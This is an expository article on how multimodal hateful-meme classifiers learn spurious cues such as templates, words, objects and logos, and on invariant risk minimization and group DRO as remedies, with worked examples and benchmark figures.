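# Invariant learning against spurious cues in multimodal harmful-content classifiers, and its limits under distribution shift

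## How a meme classifier learns the wrong cue

A harmful-content classifier estimates whether a post contains hate, harassment or some other abuse. It learns from posts that people have labelled by hand, many of which pair a picture with words. In these posts, abuse often appears alongside features that are not abusive in themselves, such as a familiar picture, a stock caption or the name of a group that abusers often target. The classifier can learn to rely on these features instead of the abuse itself, and then fail on posts where the two don't appear together. Invariant learning is a family of training methods that try to prevent this by steering the classifier towards features that relate to the label in the same way wherever a post comes from.

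### Memes and classifier outputs

*Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes*, a survey by Sharma, Alam and colleagues (2022), follows Limor Shifman in defining a meme as a group of digital items that share content, form or stance, and that many users circulate, imitate or transform. In practice the word usually means a single image with text on it. Many memes follow a meme template, a reusable image, layout or caption formula that people fill with new text or pictures. The harms the survey lists include hate, offensive content, propaganda, cyberbullying, violence and self-harm, so two datasets of "harmful memes" can contain quite different material.

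*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) defines hate more narrowly, as an attack on people for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. "Attack" covers violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority and calls for exclusion. The definition excludes attacks on terrorist groups, as well as insults to celebrities that don't target those characteristics. A classifier has to learn these exceptions from examples too.

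Most studies reduce the task to two classes, harmful or not. Some datasets also include labels for the degree of harm or for whom the meme targets. In the two-class version, the classifier typically estimates the probability that a meme is harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a post is flagged.

### Combining the picture and the words

To compare a picture with its caption, a neural network first has to convert both into numbers. An image encoder turns the picture into one or more vectors (lists of numbers), and a text encoder does the same for the caption. Designs differ mainly in when they combine the image and text information.

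Late fusion, in the version that Kiela and colleagues tested, runs an image model and a text model separately and averages their scores. An intermediate method joins the image and text vectors end to end and trains a small network on the result. Early fusion feeds image regions and words into one network, so that each can affect how the network represents the other. An example from the same paper shows why it matters when the image and text are combined. The sentence "Love the way you smell today" and a picture of a skunk are each harmless, but the sentence printed over the picture is an insult. A model that scores the sentence and the picture separately has little evidence of the insult.

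The early fusion models of 2020 mostly relied on a separate object detector to divide the picture into regions. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how research then moved to CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM) that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026, *EVL-MCoT*), and its pretraining gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify memes, researchers combine the two vectors and train a comparatively small classifier on top. Some leave CLIP itself unchanged, but *TRACE* (Koushik and Treharne, 2026) reports better results from retraining the deeper layers of CLIP's text encoder. A single vector for a whole picture can obscure a small detail that determines the correct label, so *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026)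 also matches individual words with individual patches of the image.

Generative VLMs instead convert the image into visual tokens, place these beside the text tokens and run a large language model over the whole sequence. *Beyond Hate* (2026) asks such a model whether a meme is "Hateful" or "Neutral" and takes the generated word as the label. An operator who can see the model's internal scores can also get a probability. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts the scores for the answers "yes" and "no" into two probabilities that add up to one.

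All of these systems still learn from labelled memes when they are fine-tuned for the task. A better encoder helps with irony and allusion and also makes familiar templates easier to recognize.

### How ordinary training picks up a spurious cue

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training memes x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless), it looks for the classifier f with the smallest average error on the training data:

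(1/n) Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label, so the loss is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong. It doesn't distinguish a feature that makes a meme hateful from one that merely appeared alongside hateful memes. Sharma and Patil warn that a model can therefore predict the correct class "for the wrong reason".

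In an invented example, 90 of the 100 training memes that use a certain template are hateful, so the rule "this template means hate" is right for 90 of them. In another community, people use the same template mostly for harmless jokes, and only 20 of 100 such memes are hateful. There the rule wrongly flags the other 80. The template is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

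Training may favor the template rule even when a better rule is available. Suppose the training community also has 100 memes without the template, 10 of them hateful, while in the new community 80 of 100 memes without the template are hateful. Half of all memes are now hateful in both communities. A "meaning rule" that weighs picture and words together classifies 80% of hateful memes and 80% of harmless ones correctly in either community. In the training community, the template rule gets 180 of 200 memes right and the meaning rule gets 160, so ERM favors the template. Adding a little data from the new community does not reverse this. With 1,000 memes from the training community and 100 from the new one, in the same proportions, the template rule gets 920 right (84%) and the meaning rule 880 (80%). Real networks blend such rules instead of choosing one, but ERM still pushes them towards the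 template.

The pooled average hides differences between communities. An environment is a subset of the training data, such as one platform or period, in which the link between cue and label may differ from other subsets. A feature Φ(x) is invariant if its relation to the label, P(y | Φ(x), e), is the same in every environment e. The template is not invariant, because memes that use it are hateful 90% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The meaning rule is, because 80% of the memes it flags are hateful in each environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns invariance into a training objective by seeking features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

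### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Three kinds matter for memes, and each needs a different remedy.

**Input shift** is a change in which posts appear, P(x), while each post would still deserve the same label. New topics and new picture styles are input shifts. The template example is also one, as long as every meme would get the same label in both communities, because the link between template and hate changed only through the mix of memes, not through what any post meant. Mei and colleagues describe a case from real data in which a model fine-tuned on hate about race, sex and religion failed on HarMeme, a dataset of memes about COVID-19 politics. That case is not purely input shift, since HarMeme's labels mark harm in a wider sense than hate.

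**Prevalence shift** is a change in how common harm is, P(y), while hateful memes and harmless memes each look as they did before. It can make most of a good rule's flags wrong. If only 5% of the memes in a new place are hateful, the meaning rule flags 40 of the 50 hateful memes in every thousand and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so just 17% of its flags are right, down from 80%. Prevalence shift alone could also explain the template's collapse as a cue. In the invented training data, nine in ten hateful memes and one in ten harmless memes use the template. If those two rates stay fixed while hate falls from half of all memes to about 3%, the share of hateful memes among those with the template drops from 90% to 20%. An auditor therefore needs to know how common hate is in each source before concluding that the cue is at fault.

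**Meaning shift** is a change in what a given post conveys, which changes P(y | x). Sharma and colleagues cite the cartoon character Pepe the Frog as a "floating signifier", a symbol with no fixed meaning that different groups can give their own. If the same image and text are an in-joke on one forum and a racist signal on another, a classifier that sees only the post can't label it correctly in both places. It would also need to know where or when the post appeared.

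### Accuracy, worst-group accuracy, AUROC and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of items that a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) gives full counts for an Arabic system tested on 500 memes, 148 of them hateful. The system detected 104 of the hateful memes and missed 44. It labeled 293 harmless memes correctly and wrongly flagged 59. Its accuracy is (104 + 293) / 500, or 79.4%. A program that labels every meme harmless would score 70.4% on the same test without detecting any hateful memes.

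Macro-F1 gives a low score to a program that flags nothing. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, recall is the share of the class that it identifies, and F1 is their harmonic mean. For the Arabic system, the hateful class has a precision of 104/163 (64%), a recall of 104/148 (70%) and an F1 of 0.67, while the harmless class has an F1 of 0.85. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.76, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The program that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0 for the hateful class and a macro-F1 of about 0.41.

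AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, which most papers write as 50. Entrants in the 2020 Hateful Memes competition submitted a probability for each meme, but *Vilio* (2020) notes that only the ranking of those probabilities affected the result. AUROC is useful for research on shift because it does not depend on a threshold, and a change in prevalence alone does not move it. But if a classifier's scores all rise by the same amount in a new community, its AUROC stays the same even though moderators get many more false alarms.

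Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the predefined group where it performs worst. To test for spurious cues, each group usually combines a label with a cue, such as "harmless memes with the template". In the invented training community, the template rule is 90% accurate overall but 0% accurate on that group, because it flags every meme in it. Worst-group accuracy shows this fault more plainly than any other measure here, but someone must already suspect the template and have marked which memes use it.

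### The Hateful Memes dataset

Much of the evidence on meme classifiers comes from one dataset, Hateful Memes, which Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI released in 2020. They designed it so that a classifier would need both the image and the text to identify hateful memes.

The dataset began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, and filtering and deduplication left 162,000 memes. Annotators then removed memes that were not in English or that broke other rules, such as those on nudity. They also removed memes with slurs, because a slur reveals the label from the text alone. This left about 46,000 candidates. For each one, the annotators looked for a Getty Images stock photograph that kept the meme's meaning. If they found one, they rebuilt the meme on it, and if not, they discarded the meme. This solved the licensing problem and removed accidental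 visual traces of particular meme-making tools. It also removed the original template pictures, so the dataset is of little use for testing how classifiers treat a famous template image.

Three annotators rated each rebuilt meme for hatefulness, and experts settled the serious disagreements. Agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 68.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect). For each hateful meme, the annotators then tried to make benign confounders by changing the image or the text as little as possible until the meme was no longer hateful. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the sentence about smell into a compliment, which makes a benign image confounder. Keeping the skunk but changing the text to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes a benign text confounder. (*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, by Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), uses the two names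 the other way round.) Confounders lower the score of a classifier that uses only the image or only the text, but they leave other correlations in place.

The procedure also sorts hateful memes into multimodal and unimodal hate. A meme counts as multimodal hate if annotators could make it benign by changing either the image or the text. It counts as unimodal hate if one of the two was hateful on its own, and this was nearly always the text. The original development and test sets have the same composition: 40% multimodal hate, 10% unimodal hate, 20% benign text confounders, 20% benign image confounders and 10% random benign memes. Lippe and colleagues list the counts for every split, including the "unseen" sets that the organizers added for the competition.

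| Split | Multimodal hate | Unimodal hate | Benign confounders | Random benign | Adversarial benign confounders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,300 | 1,750 | 3,200 | 2,250 | – | 8,500 |
| Development (seen) | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 | – | 500 |
| Test (seen) | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 | – | 1,000 |
| Development (unseen) | 200 | – | 200 | – | 140 | 540 |
| Test (unseen) | 729 | – | 597 | – | 674 | 2,000 |

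The training set does not follow the benchmark's intended composition. It is 36% hateful, while the seen test set is 50% hateful, so prevalence shifts within a single benchmark. The kind of hate differs even more. Unimodal hate makes up 57% of the hateful memes in the training set but only 20% of those in the seen test set, so learning to spot hateful wording helps a classifier far more in training than in the test. The unseen test set has no unimodal hate, and a third of it consists of confounders that the organizers chose, with help from VisualBERT, to be hard for early fusion models like it.

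Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy on the original test. The best baseline in the dataset paper, a VisualBERT model pretrained on captioned images, reached 69.5%. (Some later papers, including one by Yang and colleagues, give an older figure of 64.7%.) Entrants in the 2020 competition did better. An ensemble of early fusion models by Lippe and colleagues placed fourth with an AUROC of 80.5 on the unseen test set. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *DR-HM* that a fine-tuned generative model reached 84.7%, matching the annotators.

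| Classifier | Source | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Kiela and colleagues | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| Text only | Kiela and colleagues | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Late fusion | Kiela and colleagues | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| Early fusion (VisualBERT, best baseline in the dataset paper) | Kiela and colleagues | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Trained annotators | Kiela and colleagues | 84.7 | – |
| CLIP-based classifier | Koushik and Treharne | 80.7 | – |
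| Fine-tuned generative VLM, 2025 | Mei and colleagues | 82.1 | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuned generative VLM, 2026 | Cheng and colleagues | 84.7 | – |

Matching the annotators is a real advance, but only in-domain, because the models were trained on memes from the same source and construction process as the test memes. The annotators were not experts and had four hours of training. Xu and colleagues' base model, a generative VLM with seven billion parameters, scored 63.4% before fine-tuning and 83.5% after three stages of training on the dataset's own training memes, with background knowledge from Wikipedia. Some of that twenty-point gain must reflect a better grasp of memes. The rest may reflect regularities of this dataset, and the two cannot be separated with a test from the same source. GPT-4o, a general commercial model, scored 68.8% without fine-tuning in *SGoT-R1* by Wang, Su and colleagues,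 somewhat higher than Xu and colleagues' base model.

MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification), a dataset from a 2022 research competition, has 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes. Half the memes in each set are misogynous. The labels also specify the type of misogyny: shaming, stereotype, objectification or violence.

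## Which spurious cues have been found in trained classifiers

A trained network's rules aren't explicit, so researchers have to infer which spurious cues it uses. One way is to count which words, objects or images accompany the harmful label in the training data. Most of the evidence on memes comes from such counts, but they only show what a classifier could have learned. To find out what it did learn, researchers have to change a feature of a meme and check whether the prediction changes.

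### Words and objects that accompany misogyny

In *Recognizing misogynous memes*, Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues (2023) trained seven classifiers on MAMI and found that most of them mislabeled harmless memes as misogynous more often than the reverse on the test set. VisualBERT, for example, detected 89% of the misogynous memes but recognized only 44% of the harmless ones. The researchers suspected that the classifiers tied certain words and objects too closely to the misogynous label, and they devised a bias score to find them.

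The score treats a meme as a set T of elements, made up of the words in its text and the names of the objects that image-recognition software detects in the picture. A naive Bayes model, which assumes that elements occur independently of one another within each class, estimates the probability that a meme with these elements is misogynous. It then makes the same estimate without element e. The bias score of e is the average difference over the M memes that contain it:

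S(e) = (1/M) Σ [ P(misogynous | T) − P(misogynous | T without e) ]

If the other elements of a meme give it a 50% probability of being misogynous, and e is four times as common in misogynous memes as in harmless ones, adding e raises the probability to 80%. This meme therefore contributes 0.30 to the average. Scores run from −1 to +1, and an element with a score near zero favors neither label.

"Dishwasher" had the highest score of any word (0.342), followed by "chick" (0.293) and a slur for sex workers (0.289). Among depicted objects, dishwashers (0.361), brooms (0.345) and nudity (0.333) scored highest, while "woman" scored only 0.165. Cats (−0.283), dogs (−0.205) and the word "ambulance" (−0.239) pointed towards the harmless label. The researchers had expected crockery and kitchen utensils to signal sexist stereotypes, but both also pointed towards the harmless label.

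Several of the other high-scoring words were names of websites, such as "motifake", from which the dataset's creators had collected only misogynous memes. These are the clearest spurious cues on the list, since a site's name has no bearing on what a meme means. "Dishwasher" is less clear-cut. *HarmTrace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme that insults the woman in the picture by calling her a dishwasher, and a classifier that ignored the word would miss that meme.

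Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini, in *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, calculated the same score with different object-detection software. The word "dishwasher" again scored high (0.38), but the dishwasher as an object was no longer in the top ten. The top three objects were now women, earrings and lips, each at only 0.11, while penguins (−0.27) and cats (−0.26) pointed most strongly towards the harmless label. The visual cues that an audit finds therefore depend on which objects the software can identify.

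These scores describe the training data. To test the trained networks, Rizzi and colleagues put together 140 challenge memes, half of them misogynous, around the words and objects with the most extreme scores. One is a harmless joke about misusing a dishwasher, with a woman in the picture. For each cue, they measured AUROC on three comparisons: among memes that contain the cue, between misogynous memes without it and harmless memes with it, and between misogynous memes with it and harmless memes without it. A classifier that relies on "dishwasher" does badly on the second comparison because it scores the harmless dishwasher memes too high.

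VisualBERT's AUROC was 0.773 on the ordinary test set and 0.617 on the challenge memes. A smaller network that combined the text with the names of detected objects had a similar gap (0.786 against 0.657). A third network, which used an automatically written caption of the picture instead of the object names, had no gap (0.757 against 0.762). The gaps suggest that the first two networks had learned the cues, but they don't prove it, because the challenge memes differ from those in the ordinary test set and may be harder for other reasons.

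Kumari, Sinha and Ekbal (2024), in *Unintended Bias Detection and Mitigation in Misogynous Memes*, started from the errors of a trained classifier. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input words, to find the words that contributed most to false alarms on MAMI. They combined this with a ranking of words typical of the misogynous class and kept the top 50, including "woman", "kitchen", "sandwich" and "feminist". For each term t they then compared the false positive rate among memes with the term, FPRₜ, with the rate on the whole test set, FPR:

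FPRED = Σₜ | FPR − FPRₜ |

A second sum, FNRED, does the same for false negatives. Both sums are zero if the classifier's error rates are the same for every term. The paper also reports an "equality of odds" figure, which is the difference between the two sums. This figure can be misleading, because a classifier with two large but equal sums would get a perfect score of zero.

### What mitigation achieved on MAMI

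Rizzi and colleagues searched for settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the hidden layer, that gave the highest average of the ordinary and challenge AUROCs, without changing the training data or the loss function. Balducci and colleagues tried three other methods on an ensemble of five simple classifiers. The rows below are comparable only within each study.

| Study and method | Challenge memes, before → after | Ordinary test, before → after |
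|---|---|---|
| Rizzi and colleagues, new settings, text and object names | 0.657 → 0.719 | 0.786 → 0.808 |
| Rizzi and colleagues, new settings, text and caption | 0.762 → 0.793 | 0.757 → 0.780 |
| Rizzi and colleagues, new settings, VisualBERT | 0.617 → 0.617 | 0.773 → 0.773 |
| Balducci and colleagues, masking in training | 0.799 → 0.819 | 0.779 → 0.765 |
| Balducci and colleagues, correction by class of cue | 0.799 → 0.815 | 0.779 → 0.773 |
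| Balducci and colleagues, correction by individual cue | 0.799 → 0.810 | 0.779 → 0.772 |

In the study by Rizzi and colleagues, only the text-and-caption network improved by a statistically significant amount. Its probabilities moved towards the correct label on 86 of the 140 challenge memes (61%), but by more than ten percentage points on only 36 of them. The search left VisualBERT, the most cue-dependent of the three models, at its original settings. The search used nine tenths of the challenge memes at a time and kept the remaining tenth for testing, so the test memes were new but contained the same cues. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that treating one slur as a cue does not address its synonyms.

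In the same study, an older resampling method, which changes the mix of training memes, did better on the challenge memes (0.790 and 0.818 for the two smaller networks), but it lowered the networks' ordinary test scores to 0.729 and 0.739.

Balducci and colleagues' masking method replaces a cue word with a placeholder, but only in the class that the word favors. For example, it masks "dishwasher" in misogynous training memes but not in harmless ones. If applied as described, this could teach a classifier that the word signals a harmless meme, reversing the spurious cue instead of removing it. The two corrections need no retraining. If a meme contains a cue for misogyny, they multiply its misogyny score by a factor below one. The factor is smaller when the ensemble performs poorly on memes with such cues. This reduces false alarms but also lowers the scores of misogynous memes that contain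 the cue. All three methods slightly reduce accuracy on the ordinary test. None of them raised the average of the two AUROCs for image-only classifiers (0.648 before, 0.640 to 0.643 after).

Kumari and colleagues added two modules to VisualBERT, one that retains context from the text and one that lists relations between depicted objects, such as a woman holding a pan. They also added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of memes with the same label. On MAMI, macro-F1 rose from 71.4 to 79.6, while FPRED fell from 11.78 to 6.98 and FNRED from 7.89 to 3.63. (The paper's running text instead gives the baseline figures as 73.84, 12.35 and 4.33.) Without the contrastive loss, the new network had an FPRED of 12.07, no better than the baseline's 11.78.

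The method also reduced both sums on Hateful Memes and on a set of COVID-19 memes. On Memotion 2, a more varied collection, it made both worse, raising FPRED from 14.6 to 17.9 and FNRED from 10.8 to 14.7. The "equality of odds" figure still improved, from 3.8 to 3.2, because the two sums moved closer together, so it is misleading as the only measure of fairness.

### Templates

None of these cue lists covers templates directly, although Rizzi and colleagues link the cat and dog objects to popular templates. Identifying a meme's template requires a catalogue to compare it with. In *A Template Is All You Meme*, Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023) built one from Know Your Meme, a website where users document memes. The catalogue contains 5,220 templates and 49,531 examples of their use.

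The matching method converts each meme into a vector with CLIP and finds the nearest template. The meme counts as an instance of that template if its distance from it is within a threshold based on the template's known examples. The most lenient threshold is the largest distance between the template and any of its examples. Stricter thresholds use the mean, median or 25th percentile of those distances. A meme beyond the threshold counts as having no template and gets its own identifier.

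Bates and colleagues inspected the 500 memes in each of four datasets that most closely matched a template. In Memotion 3, 62% of these memes were the matched template or a customized version of it. The share was 54% in FigMemes (memes from the 4chan board /pol/), 40% in MultiOFF (memes about the 2016 US election) and 30% in MAMI. In half of the MAMI pairs, the meme and the template appeared unrelated. The rates for whole datasets are probably lower, because these were the closest matches. A match also doesn't show that the template predicts the label.

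Their splitting tool, TSplit, puts all memes that share a template together in either the training set or the test set. They used it in two experiments. In the first, they kept each dataset's original test set and compared a smaller training set selected by TSplit with a random selection of the same size. The original test set could still share templates with the training set, so this experiment tests TSplit as a sampling method more than it tests reliance on templates. In the second, they pooled all the memes and split them again so that no template in the test set appeared in training. The table gives average F1 over five runs with the largest CLIP encoder and the most lenient threshold.

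| Dataset | Full training set, original test | TSplit selection, original test | Random selection, original test | New split of all memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiOFF | 63.6 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Memotion 3, sentiment | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 35.0 |
| Memotion 3, emotion | 81.7 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 80.6 |
| FigMemes | 47.8 | 47.8 | 45.2 | 50.8 |
| MAMI, misogyny | 71.8 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 86.3 |
| MAMI, type of misogyny | 56.6 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 61.2 |

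The TSplit selection averaged 58.7 over the six tasks on the original test sets, compared with 58.0 for the full training set and 58.2 for the random selection. Scores on some datasets varied by several points between runs, so these differences are too small to mean much. With the two smaller CLIP encoders, the full training set had the higher average.

On the new splits, where every template in the test is new, the score for detecting misogyny in MAMI rose by more than 14 points, while the score on MultiOFF fell by about four points on a test of roughly 150 memes. The rise is surprising because a classifier that relied heavily on familiar templates should do worse on new ones. Bates and colleagues conclude that separating the templates forces a model to learn more general properties of memes.

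A simpler explanation for the MAMI result is that the new test set contains different memes, and the official one appears to be unusually hard for classifiers trained on MAMI. Rizzi and colleagues found that VisualBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.84 on held-out parts of the training data but only 0.65 on the official test. Because the memes were pooled, about ten in eleven of the new test memes come from the original training set, so an ordinary random split might have raised the score just as much. Isolating the effect of templates would require comparing a random split of the pooled memes with the TSplit version.

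The evidence that trained classifiers rely on templates is thus weaker than the evidence that they rely on words and objects, at least in these datasets. Whether a template is sometimes legitimate evidence of what a meme means is a separate question.

Most datasets don't allow a clean test. Meme3W, which Li and colleagues released in August 2026, contains 10,662 memes from four earlier collections, including MAMI and Hateful Memes. They removed exact duplicates and kept groups of near-duplicates together in the training, validation or test set, which prevents a classifier from scoring well by remembering a particular image. But they treated memes that reuse a template with different text or pictures as distinct samples, so the same template can appear in both training and test, and a classifier can still benefit from recognizing it.

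Meme3W offers another way to check whether a classifier labels memes correctly for the right reasons. For each harmful meme, it records who is attacked and which words and image regions refer to them. Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative VLM, gave the correct harmfulness label for 73.8% of all test memes, but it got both the label and the full record right for only 17.6% of the harmful ones. Li and colleagues' training method raised these figures to 80.2% and 52.5%. A badly drawn box around an image region is enough to make a record count as wrong, so the gap between the two figures exaggerates how often the model misunderstood the attack.

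### What happens when the meme changes

The most direct evidence comes from changing a meme and comparing the classifier's predictions before and after. In an example from MAMI, Kumari and colleagues' baseline classifier wrongly labeled a harmless meme with the word "dishwasher" as misogynous. When they replaced the word with "pot", the prediction changed. The word therefore affected that prediction, but one meme isn't enough to tell how often it affects others.

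*SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence for a different cue, logos. Adding some logos to memes from Hateful Memes shifts CLIP-based classifiers towards "harmless", although the logos have no clear connection in meaning with harmlessness. The rest of the meme stays the same, so the logo must cause the shift. The association probably comes from CLIP's pretraining on web images, since Hateful Memes consists of memes rebuilt on stock photographs. If so, counting words or objects in the labelled memes would not have revealed it.

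A logo should leave the prediction unchanged. Benign confounders test the opposite case, a small change that *should* alter the prediction. Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, use them to estimate how much a classifier relies on the combination of image and text. If f is the classifier's output, their measure for a hateful meme is

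f(hateful text, hateful image) − [ f(hateful text, benign image) + f(benign text, hateful image) ]

where "hateful" refers to the parts of the original meme, even if each is innocent on its own. In the skunk example, a perfect classifier outputs 1 for the original and 0 for both confounders, so the result is 1. Suppose another classifier looks only at the text and outputs 0.9 for "Love the way you smell today" over any picture and 0.1 for the benign sentence. Its result is 0.9 − (0.9 + 0.1), or −0.1. The measure also depends on the general level of the outputs: a classifier that always outputs 0.5 gets −0.5 although it uses neither the image nor the text.

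Miyanishi and Nguyen applied the measure to 162 hateful memes from the development set, leaving out unimodal hate. Most had either an image confounder or a text confounder but not both, so the researchers used a randomly chosen image or text in place of the missing one. These random substitutes change far more of the meme than a real confounder does.

Miyanishi and Nguyen also examined how the image and text contribute inside the network. In a transformer, attention weights control how much each word or image region affects the others. The method increases these weights from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds. It then separates the total into links within the image, within the text and between the two, and subtracts the confounders' values from the hateful meme's. They report that the separated scores describe the causal effect accurately, while the undivided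 total does not. The three transformer models they compared also behaved differently, so a finding about how one classifier combines image and text may not hold for another trained on the same memes.

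## The case for training objectives that enforce invariance

Most attempts to remove spurious cues from MAMI classifiers relied on lists of cues, none of which covered templates or logos. Supporters of invariant learning argue that no such list can be complete, and that none is needed if the training memes come from several sources. A template that signals hate on one forum will probably be a weaker signal on another. A training method can detect that variation and discourage the classifier from using the template, even if nobody has identified it as a spurious cue.

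*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the argument with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can learn to classify the animals by background and then fail on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that grass is not what makes an animal a cow. Shuffling all the photographs together, as researchers usually do before training, destroys this evidence. The same happens when someone compiles a meme dataset from several platforms without recording where each meme came from.

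Comparing sources can only expose a cue that appears in the training memes. If hardly any of them carry a logo, the comparison won't reveal an association with logos that CLIP learned in pretraining.

### From the constraint to a penalty

IRM treats a classifier as two parts. A network Φ turns a meme into features, and a final classifier w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM looks for the Φ and w that

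minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

where w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The constraint says that nobody could improve the predictions for one environment by retraining w on that environment alone. With cross-entropy loss, the best possible w outputs the true probability of hate given the features. The constraint therefore requires P(y | Φ(x), e) to be the same in every environment, which is the definition of invariance. Features that carry no information can meet this requirement too, so the objective also has to keep the ordinary loss low.

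Solving this problem directly is impractical, because every change to Φ would mean finding the best classifier for each environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that grows as w moves away from the best classifier in each environment. The slope of the loss with respect to w works better as a penalty than the distance between w and the best classifier, because the slope is zero when w is optimal and changes smoothly elsewhere. Even in a simple linear model, when Φ shrinks a spurious feature almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight on it, so the distance is large right next to the solution and falls as Φ amplifies the feature.

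One more simplification is possible because doubling the features and halving w leaves every prediction unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed w at the number 1 and left all the learning to Φ, which now outputs the classifier's score. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the scores in environment e by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss there. If it would, the classifier is underconfident or overconfident in that environment. The setting λ determines how heavily the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. The penalty is an approximation, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can have zero penalty without being invariant.

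### A template and a content feature in two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they had colored red or green. In training, color predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but in the test, the link between color and label was reversed. The same proportions can be applied to a hypothetical set of memes, half of them hateful in each environment. Each meme may have two features: a particular template, and a content feature that reflects what the picture and words mean together. A feature agrees with the label if it is present in a hateful meme or absent from a harmless one. The log-odds of a feature that agrees with a share p of the labels are ln(p / (1 − p)).

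| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Template's log-odds | 1.39 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Content agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Content's log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

ERM pools the two training environments, where the template agrees with 85% of the labels and so has log-odds of 1.73. If the template and the content err independently, the best pooled classifier adds their log-odds, counting each as positive if it indicates hate and negative if it doesn't. When the two conflict, the template's 1.73 outweighs the content's 1.10, so the classifier always follows the template. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

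For a classifier that uses one feature with log-odds c, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty works out as

c × (σ(c) − pₑ)

where σ(c) is the probability that corresponds to c, and pₑ is the share of labels the feature agrees with in environment e. For the content feature, c = 1.10 corresponds to 75%, which is correct in both environments, so the penalty is zero. For the template, c = 1.73 corresponds to 85%. That is five points too high in the first environment and five points too low in the second, so the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087 and their squares add up to 0.015. No other value of c removes the penalty, except zero, which means ignoring the template.

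A penalty of 0.015 is small compared with the ordinary loss. Summed over the two environments, the cross-entropy is 0.85 for the template classifier and 1.12 for the content classifier, so the content classifier has the lower total loss only if the penalty weight λ is above roughly 20. In practice, λ is often far larger, and researchers have to search for a good value.

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) reports that on the reversed digit test, ERM reached 17% accuracy and IRM 66.9%, close to the 75% that a classifier using shape perfectly would get. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, for linear models, invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments extends to unsampled environments, but they could not extend the proof to neural networks.

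### Group DRO and the choice of groups

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimize over θ: max over g of R_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and R_g for the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an algorithm that gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts the weights as training proceeds. For each example, it takes three steps:

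1. Multiply the weight of the example's group, q_g, by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
2. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update the network on the example in proportion to q_g.

Suppose two groups start with a weight of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.6, and η is 0.5 (deliberately large). After one example from each, the weights are 0.33 and 0.67, so the network now learns mostly from the group with the higher loss.

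Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three tasks with a known spurious cue. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is the background. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair color, and the cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is the presence of words such as "never". Each group combines a label with a cue. The table compares group DRO with ERM and with upweighting, which samples all groups equally often throughout training.

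| Task | Worst-group accuracy: ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Average accuracy: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
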